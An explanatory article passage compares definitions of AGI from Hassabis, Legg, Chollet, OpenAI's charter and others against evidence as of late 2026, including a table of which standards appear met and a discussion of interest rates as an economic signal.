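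*'It's Soon'*, a Free Press Journal report from October, said Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is a good test of originality, since the answer can't be in the training data. But hardly any physicist of the time could have passed it, and a model might fail because so little text survives from before 1911, not because it lacks the ability.

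Legg and Hassabis therefore give similar dates for very different achievements. Legg's standard is roughly what a competent adult can do, while Hassabis's includes one of the greatest discoveries in the history of science. If both forecasts are right, very little time will separate the two achievements.

### Which definitions the evidence satisfies

| Standard | Met by December 2026? | Main evidence |
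|---|---|---|
| Can attempt tasks nobody trained it for (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes | Language models since 2023 |
| Learns new tasks as efficiently as people (Chollet) | For unfamiliar games, apart from prior knowledge | Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | No official score for the newest models |
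| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No | 41.3% on freelance projects, and weak physical skills |
| Can create a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | Not shown | No known example |
| Has the full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | No | No model met Epoch's standard on any task |

OpenAI's definition of AGI is one of those that the strongest systems most clearly fail to meet. Its charter requires a system to outperform people, while the Remote Labor Index counts a project as a success if the agent only matches the professional. Even by this easier standard, and on projects that need no physical work, the best agent succeeds less than half the time.

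Definitions based on economic effects also remain unmet. Halperin told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real (after-inflation) interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, real rates should be close to 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes only part of that rise to spending on AI. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that found long-term US government bond yields fell by over a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Investors could be wrong, and AGI might exist for years before it changed the economy, so interest rates and bond yields are evidence about AGI's expected effects rather than its abilities.

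If AGI means a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, how close the strongest systems are depends largely on what counts as one task. The best models probably already match a typical adult on most short tasks, such as answering a question, solving a puzzle or writing a short piece, but they don't yet do so on most projects that take days, with unclear aims and nobody checking each step.
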